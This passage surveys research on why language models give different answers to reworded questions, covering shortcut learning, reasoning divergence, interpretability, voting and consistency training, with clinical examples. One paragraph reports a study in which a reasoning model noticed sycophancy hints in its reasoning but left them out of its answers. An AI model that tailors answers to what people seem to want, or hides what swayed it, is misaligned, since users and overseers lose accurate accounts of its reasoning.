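A model can also learn a shortcut. If questions about countries in its training text usually have one grammatical pattern and questions about composers another, the pattern alone helps predict the kind of answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately by training OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements that linked pairs of names, such as a city and its country. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, but every pattern meant only that the two names were related. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model completed a pair correctly after this training.

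| Wording | Pattern used for this kind of fact | Pattern used for another kind |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |
| Random words in the same grammatical roles | 13% | 24% |

The model gave fewer than half as many right answers when the same names appeared in the sentence pattern of another kind of fact. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. Shaib and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but that example is not typical of this experiment, where random words usually prevented a correct answer.

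The experiment shows that training can create such a shortcut, but not how often ordinary training does, because real text links subjects and patterns less strictly. Shaib and colleagues' tests on models without the special training gave mixed results. When they used prompts with synonyms to have OLMo-2-7B classify the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy fell from 85% with the usual pattern to 48% with a pattern from another task. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, scored 33% with both patterns, and on a test of inference between sentences it dropped only from 84% to 81%. The ReAct agents that failed when their worked examples came from another type of task may have relied on a similar shortcut.

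### Reasoning that takes another path

When a model reasons before it answers, the close decisions usually come before the final answer, because the written steps have largely settled it by then. To find these decisions, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had GPT-3.5 write an answer, then went back to each token, substituted likely alternatives and had the model continue many times from each one. At certain "forking tokens", the likely outcome changed abruptly. On one HotpotQA question, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when it changed to Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at a meaningful word, such as a year, and others at a punctuation mark.

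*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives examples of how the choice of one token can lead a model to leave out part of a problem. The researchers weakened a component of Llama-3.2-3B's internal state that favours frequent tokens. In one problem, the unaltered model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. The altered model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. The paper presents only three such cases, as illustrations.

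Models that reason at length can correct themselves, but not reliably. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two models competition mathematics problems, each with a complete solution from which the stated final answer had been removed. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 94.8% of the problems when the supplied reasoning was correct, but 28.5% when the researchers had changed the result in it by 1 or 10. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. This was a severe test, because an ordinary early slip is less persuasive than a complete solution. On the researchers' own benchmark of flawed first steps, the largest loss among eight models was 11.4%.

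None of these three studies reworded the question, but rewording can probably start a similar divergence, since rounding differences on a busy server are enough to change a written solution. *AgentDiff* (2026) studies rewording directly, in agents whose results changed after a rewrite. It measures how deep a divergence goes by counting how many steps in a row, after the first difference, match nothing later in the original run. Rewriting the parts that carry meaning led to deeper divergence than changing the presentation.

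Longer reasoning should therefore have two opposing effects. Each extra token gives the reasoning another chance to diverge. But on a problem the model can work out, different routes lead to the same number, and a check can expose an error. In the earlier example, if sound reasoning added 3 to the log-odds of surgery, the probability would rise from 52% to 96%, and a shift of 0.2 would no longer matter. If the question is about an obscure date the model never learned, more steps add no evidence, and each path may end in a different guess. This would explain why reasoning made Qwen 3 models steadier in mathematics but often less steady on SimpleQA.

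### Clues about the person asking

Models learn from text in which people often adapt their answers to the person asking. A question in medical terms, for example, usually gets a more technical reply than one in everyday language. Training on people's ratings could strengthen this tendency if raters prefer replies that suit what the asker seems to want. A model might then recommend less medical care to a patient who sounds apologetic, because apologetic patients in its training text often had minor complaints.

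The evidence for this is indirect. Models changed their advice when Gourabathina and colleagues made patients sound dramatic or unsure. But they also changed it when a message contained extra spaces, so much of the effect could come from a general sensitivity to small changes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested reasoning models on prompts with hints intended to trigger sycophancy, the tendency to give people the answer they seem to want. In 80 of 82 cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. This suggests that someone who reads only the answer might never learn that the model noticed such a hint. However, a hint adds information to the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of rewording.

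A better test would state who is writing and how ill they are in every version of the prompt. If tone changes the answer because it is a clue about the writer, its effect should shrink when the prompt already includes those facts.

### Evidence from inside the models

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can compare the hidden states for two wordings, but they have to change the states to find out which differences affect the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the usual method, activation patching, with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher stores a hidden state from the first prompt, then runs the second with that state in place of the corresponding one. If the model now completes the second prompt with "Paris", the stored state was enough to produce that answer.

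Huang and colleagues used this method on their political statements. They copied the state at the last token of the original prompt into the model's run on the reworded prompt. In the middle and later layers, this largely restored the original rating. Copying only one component of a layer had a much weaker effect. Because the model computes its rating from the state at the last token, any effect of wording on the rating must eventually reach that state. The experiment therefore shows where researchers can undo the effect but, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, not where it originates. It also covers few harmless rewordings. In the two larger models, these caused too few reversals to analyse, so the researchers patched only statements whose meaning they had reversed.

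Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a more general explanation. Let h be the hidden state for one prompt, Δh its difference from the state for an equivalent prompt, and p the probability of the right answer. If the two states are close, then approximately

|Δ ln p| ≤ ‖∇ ln p‖ · ‖Δh‖.

The first factor on the right measures how much the answer's probability changes when the state changes slightly, and the second is the distance between the states. In Llama-3.2-3B, that distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. By contrast, in an image classifier, the states for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move the states of equivalent prompts apart, which allows the answers to differ.

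The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier's states were scaled to length 1 and so could be at most 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. Some of the growth may come from larger numbers in later layers. A high upper limit also doesn't mean the actual difference is large.

Liu and Chu also intervened, by overwriting one prompt's hidden state with the other's. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in ln p between the prompts was 2.49 before the intervention, a twelvefold difference in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the gap to 1.66, and doing so three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This confirms that the hidden states carry the difference, but copying a state from one run to another should make the outputs more alike anyway. The initial gap may also overstate the problem. Several of their templates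 didn't end with "Answer:", so the model may have been about to write a word rather than a letter, which lowers the probability of the right letter without changing which option the model ranks highest.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on five wordings of an instruction to count tokens, where the right answer was 10. The original wording produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced 10. Just before one of the last layers, the model's state for the original wording corresponded to 10, so later processing changed a correct count. For one of the wordings that produced 10, the state at the same point corresponded to 8. The researchers found no single mechanism, so they reported each wording separately.

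*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines tools that describe a model's computation as a set of active features with human-readable labels. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the two sentences' features by 73% in the worst layer, and heavier paraphrasing reduced it by 95%. These drops may reflect the tools more than the models, since a model can give the same answer while its labelled features change.

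### Lack of knowledge or failure to use it

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but failed to recall it for that wording. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appeared and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They had excluded facts that seemed easy to guess. A model counted as knowing the Oasis fact only if it also answered four questions without the article, two about the club and two about the band. It had eight attempts at each question, and more than half of the graded responses had to be right.

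GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Failed recall is therefore common, even in strong models. The 25% to 33% figure overestimates the effect of rewording, because asking which band played at a club is a different question from asking where the band played. Models did worse when the question reversed the order in the article, but they recognised the right answer among several options equally well in either order.

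*Same Question, Different Answers* uses a simpler criterion and treats one right answer among several wordings as strong evidence of knowledge, arguing that a lucky guess is very unlikely when thousands of answers are possible. But some guesses are much more likely than others. Asked for the nationality of an obscure painter with an Italian name, a model will probably say Italian. If each guess has a 20% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, at least one of ten will be right 89% of the time. Guesses for different wordings often repeat, which lowers this figure, but luck remains a serious possibility.

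The number of right answers a model gives across different wordings of a question is more informative than whether it gives any. Suppose a model that knows a fact answers correctly for 70% of wordings, and a model that is guessing does so for 10%. Five right answers out of ten are then about 69 times as likely if the model knows the fact as if it is guessing. Exactly one right answer out of ten is about 2,800 times as likely if it is guessing. The conclusion would be different if rare wordings are the only ones that get a model to give some of the facts it knows, and answers alone can't rule that out.

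*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used patching to copy hidden states from a written chain of reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer at once. A copied state could produce the right answer even if its chain had ended in a wrong one. But the experiment tried the state at every token of the chain, in several layers, and with so many attempts, some may succeed by chance.

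*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports an experiment on 42 yes-or-no questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. Copying in the model's internal state from a related question gave the right answer in 57.1% of cases, compared with 31.0% for a control that used the state from a random question. However, the experiment swapped states in the last layer, from which the model computes its answer directly, so the swap may have copied over the other question's answer. In that case, the result would not be evidence of whether the model already had the right answer.

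## What makes answers more stable, and what does it cost?

Developers can make a model's answers much more stable by combining its answers to several wordings of a question or by training it to treat those wordings alike. The gains in accuracy are smaller and less certain, because a model often makes the same mistake however the question is worded. Sending a case to a person when the answers disagree catches some mistakes, but it takes staff time and misses many others.

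### Voting over several wordings

A program can ask a question in five wordings and return the most common answer. Suppose the answer is yes or no, and the model has the same chance p of being right in each wording, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(5, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 3, 4 and 5,

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k wordings out of five. A model that is right 70% of the time reaches 84%, but one that is right 40% of the time falls to 32%. Voting is kinder to weak models when there are more than two possible answers, because the wrong votes may split. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on average and three wrong ones get 20% each, the right answer wins 51% of the time, with ties broken at random.

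In practice the errors are not independent. If a model never learned a fact, no wording will bring it out. Suppose a model is right in 90% of wordings for three quarters of the questions and in 10% of wordings for the rest. Its average is again 70%, but voting over five wordings only raises this to 75%, and adding more wordings can't raise it further. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this more generally. Voting can't remove all errors if something the voters share can push them below an even chance of being right. The paper also estimates what correlated votes are worth. If ρ is the correlation between votes, n of them settle on a result about as firmly as

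n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, five votes are worth about 2.3. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand are worth only about ten.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, taking the most common answer across paraphrases was usually less accurate than using the answer to the original wording. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, this kind of voting was more accurate in 8 of 52 comparisons, less accurate in 39 and equal in 5. Faulty paraphrases explain some of this. On GSM8K, voting helped only one of the 13 models with the ordinary filter, but it helped 7 when GPT-5 had also approved every paraphrase. A developer who votes over paraphrases therefore has to pay for checking them as well as for the extra answers.

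Voting across differently worded prompts makes answers steadier. In a text-labelling task described in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's agreement score rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with a vote over five, and to 0.95 with ten. The researchers warn that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more correct.

Asking several models instead of one is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine LLM judges was only about as useful as two independent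 ones.

### Voting over one wording

Voting over rewordings is easily confused with self-consistency, a method that researchers at Google introduced in 2022. Self-consistency samples many chains of thought from the same prompt and takes the most common final answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites an early result on GSM8K, in which 40 samples raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

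Taking a majority vote over many samples removes the randomness of sampling but not the effect of the wording, and it can even make conflicts between wordings more frequent. Suppose a model chooses between surgery and radiation, and recommends surgery 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Single answers to the two wordings conflict 52% of the time. With a vote over 101 samples of each wording, the model almost always recommends surgery for the first and radiation for the second, so the recommendations conflict about 96% of the time. If the model favors surgery under both wordings, voting removes nearly all conflicts.

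The gains also depend on how much the samples vary. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so extra runs could correct almost nothing. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested self-consistency on 200 radiology questions with eight models, mostly with 20 samples per question. The extra samples improved results only slightly. Average accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay, fell from 9.4% to 9.1%.

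One way to combine the two methods is to give each sample a different prompt. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried this on 50 olympiad problems with gpt-oss-120b, using prompts that suggested different strategies, such as working backwards. Eight attempts with one prompt solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts solved 40, 40 and 38. Nitarach concludes that more variety makes performance worse, but each mixture had only one run, and runs with the single prompt ranged from 34 to 42. The results therefore don't establish that variety helps or hurts. The experiment also varied strategies, which can differ in quality more than faithful rewordings should.

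### Letting the model paraphrase the question

Voting treats each wording separately. *Same Question, Different Answers* also tests self-paraphrasing on part of SimpleQA. This method uses a single prompt to have the model write several paraphrases, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give one answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
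| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

The researchers count this as an improvement for six of the seven models, because the share of right answers rose. But five of those six changed mostly by answering questions they had previously declined, and they usually got those wrong. GPT-3.5 gave about nine additional wrong answers for every additional right one. Only GPT-4.1 gained right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

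Whether such a trade is acceptable depends on what a wrong answer leads to. A doctor who wants ideas for a puzzling case might tolerate nine bad suggestions for one good one, if each is quick to rule out. The trade would be unacceptable for a patient at home asking whether two drugs are safe together. If the model declines to answer, the patient may call a pharmacist, but a confident wrong answer leaves the patient with no reason to call. By this standard, GPT-4o, the one model that counts as a failure, may have improved, because its right answers fell by 2.5 points while its wrong answers fell by 6.6.

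The experiment measured only what share of answers were right, wrong or declined, so it is still unknown whether a model that paraphrases a question for itself gives more consistent answers when users word the question differently.

### Training a model to ignore the wording

All the methods so far add work to every question. Consistency training instead changes the model by rewarding it for giving similar responses to two versions of the same prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) traces the approach to work from 2024 that matched the model's outputs and work from 2025 that matched its internal activations. By August 2026, *Position* (2026) had argued that developers should optimise language models for self-consistency in general, including across paraphrases.

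Training a model only for consistency can make it less accurate. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about chest X-rays. On one image, it firmly answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" but leaned towards no for "Is pleural fluid present?" When they first trained it only to give the same probabilities for both wordings, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Its answers became almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy dropped to chance.

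They then added a second term to the quantity that training minimises. Let p and q be the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" under the two wordings, and let y be the right answer. The new objective is

½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] − λ [ln p(y) + ln q(y)].

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The first part therefore penalises disagreement between the two wordings. The second part penalises a low probability for the right answer under either wording, and λ sets its weight. With this objective, the flip rate, here the share of questions whose answer changed when the question was paraphrased, fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On images from another collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

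These starting rates may exaggerate the problem. Sadanandan and Behzadan say they selected evaluation pairs on which the untrained model was nearly undecided, and they report a flip rate of only 0.16% in the wider test set. The training took little compute because it adjusted only a small set of added parameters, equal to about 0.1% of the model.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a larger training set from multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the roughly 10,000 questions that Llama answered correctly in every order for only one or two of the three wordings. The training examples taught models to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option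 was still right before answering.

To measure consistency, Choi takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averages it over all questions, and then takes the negative base-2 logarithm. The table converts the published scores back into that average standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Model and subject | Spread between wordings | Accuracy |
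|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 22.0 → 16.2 | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 26.4 → 20.1 | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 15.8 → 13.8 | 69.7% → 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 15.1 → 16.3 | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, general knowledge | 13.9 → 13.2 | 80.2% → 82.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, mathematics | 4.5 → 3.5 | 94.2% → 95.1% |

Training reduced the spread in five of the six rows. Llama gained the most, but the comparison favours it. The untrained Llama happened to be unstable on the test questions, so almost any change to the model would probably have made it look steadier. Mistral and Qwen didn't have this advantage, and their gains were much smaller. In mathematics, Llama became steadier but lost more than five points of accuracy.

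Both of these studies needed an answer key, but *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without one. The method puts each question into 4 to 15 prompt templates and takes the model's majority answer as the target, leaving out questions without a strict majority. It trains the model to give that answer under every template, and it pulls the model's less confident predictions towards its more confident ones. On 11 datasets, Qwen2.5-3B's average agreement between templates rose by 11.6 percentage points. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, rose by 8.9.

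When the majority answer is wrong, training reinforces the error. The majority answers were especially unreliable on three of the 11 datasets. Agreement still rose by one to four points on all three, but F1 barely moved on one and fell slightly on the other two. A developer without an answer key could measure the rise in agreement but not the change in F1.

The choice of training reward also matters. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a Llama model with 1 billion parameters give steadier advice about jobs and investments. Their reward compares how much information the responses contain, measured by entropy. Two responses can contain equal amounts of information but recommend different careers, so a good score doesn't guarantee the same advice.

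None of these four studies trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. A hospital that uses a commercial model through a service usually can't set the training objective, so it has to rely on the developer for this remedy.

### Fixed forms and better information

A hospital can control what goes into the prompt by asking for a patient's age, main symptom, time of onset, severity, medications and allergies in separate fields, with tick boxes for warning signs, instead of passing on the patient's message. The software then builds the prompt in the same order and vocabulary every time. Differences in spelling, tone, sentence structure and wording, such as "denies chest pain" versus "no chest pain", never reach the model.

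The form also leaves out whatever its designer didn't anticipate. "It feels like the clot I had in 2019" may not fit any field, and a severity of 7 out of 10 is less informative than "I can't lift the kettle". An empty box may mean that the symptom is absent or that the patient skipped the question, so a form needs separate options for "no" and "don't know". One reasonable compromise is to give the model both the form and the patient's own account, and have a person review any case in which adding the account changes the decision. This keeps more information but makes the answers somewhat less stable.

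If a language model fills in the form from free text, the sensitivity to wording may move to that step. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a system that answered 1,664 questions about patient records, each in two wordings. After expert review, 35 pairs had one right and one wrong answer, and in 16 of them the error was clinically significant. Those 16 are about 1% of the questions, a low rate for a single question, but the risk adds up over a form with 30 fields.

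Better information in the prompt can improve answers more than a tidier format. Wind and colleagues had clinicians write a short explanation of the relevant facts for each radiology question. Across 34 models, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. Correct answers also became more consistent across repeated samples, as one would expect if evidence turns close decisions into clear ones. But the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so the result is an upper limit. When the models instead received passages that software retrieved from a radiology website, accuracy was 76.0% and high-risk errors were 9.6%.

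### Using disagreement as a warning

A program can treat disagreement among answers as a sign of doubt instead of hiding it with a vote. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang and Chen (2024) proposed this for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. The user asks the question in several wordings and uses the similarity of the answers to estimate confidence. In a clinic, software could act on unanimous answers and send the rest to a doctor.

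The warning can only catch errors that vary with the wording, and the Finnish figures give a rough idea of how many don't. After expert review, 63 answers to the first wording were wrong. Only 35 pairs in total had one right and one wrong answer, so at least 28 of those 63 questions must also have received a wrong answer in the second wording. Comparing the answers would expose these errors only if the two wrong answers differed. Hariprasad's results for Gemma 2 are worse, since the model's unanimous answers were no more accurate than its answers overall.

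Repeated samples of one wording can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer MedQA questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. Wind and colleagues found that right answers averaged 94.9 and high-risk errors 87.8 on a scale where 100 means that every sample gives the same answer. About two thirds of the high-risk errors scored at least 80, so a warning triggered by scores below 80 would have missed them.

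Wang and colleagues try to detect when unanimous answers are wrong. Their system has the model search for evidence against its own answer and then answer eight more times with that evidence in the prompt. Wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases, depending on the test, and right ones in 3.3% to 5.5%. A second check measures whether the eight explanations support one another. The system combines the two checks into a score and answers only when the score is high enough.

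On MedQA, this system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. At these rates, across all 746 questions, doctors would review about 333 cases to catch 63 errors, or roughly five cases per error, and 37 errors would still get through. The system also more than doubles the computation. This may be worthwhile for treatment decisions, but even a modest reduction in errors can take a lot of staff time.

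*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) slightly improved the choice of which questions to decline by combining disagreement between different models with disagreement between samples. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, accuracy on the 80% of questions not declined rose from 59.5% to 60.2%.

The threshold for raising an alarm can be higher or lower than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) bases the threshold on measured error patterns and the seriousness of each kind of mistake. A clinic might let software advise a patient to stay at home only if all five wordings of the question lead to that advice, and alert a nurse otherwise. This rule produces more false alarms. If each wording independently triggers an alarm in 5% of harmless cases, the nurse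 will be alerted in 23% of them.

### Checking that the model still notices real changes

Training and voting can both make a model consistently wrong, as with the X-ray model that always answered "Yes". Training can also teach a model to ignore small differences that matter. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that medical advice should still vary with age, other illnesses and pregnancy. In a long case description, each of these may take only a word or two.

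Negation is the hardest case. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" share most of their words, but on a clear X-ray the right answers are no and yes. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a component of MedGemma that, on one image, was strongly active for questions of the first kind and inactive for questions of the second. In one example, the same component also contributed to a harmful change of answer between two wordings that both asked whether something was present. Training that silenced the component might therefore prevent that change but also make the model worse at telling presence from exclusion, though they did not test this.

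Hejabi and colleagues made a partial check by measuring the distances between the model's internal states before and after training on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Examples with the same label moved closer together, while the average distance between the labels grew from 0.028 to 0.032. So the training did not blur the distinction between the labels, at least on that task.

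A more direct test combines harmless rewordings with real changes of fact. The tester writes a case in five wordings, then changes one decisive fact and writes the new case in five wordings too. Clinicians determine the right decision for each case beforehand. The rewordings should alter many words, while the change of fact should alter as few as possible, for example by deleting "no" before "chest pain". Otherwise a model could pass by reacting to the amount of text that changed. The tester also runs each prompt several times to provide the retest baseline.

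The test produces two scores: the share of harmless rewordings that leave the decision the same, and the share of real changes that lead to the right new decision. They should stay separate because systems that fail in different ways can have the same average. A model that always recommends a clinic visit scores 100% on the first and, if every change makes a visit unnecessary, 0% on the second. A coin toss between two options scores 50% on both, so its average is also 50%. Some changes of fact should call for more caution and others for less, so that a model can't pass by always becoming more cautious.

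The same design guards against the opposite mistake, which is concluding that a model responded to a changed fact when it only responded to the edit itself. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effect of a targeted change in the prompt with the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. Of 14 effects that stood out from the variation between repeated runs, 12 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop. Even so, a tester who deletes "no" and sees the decision change should check whether an edit that keeps the sentence's meaning changes the decision just as often.
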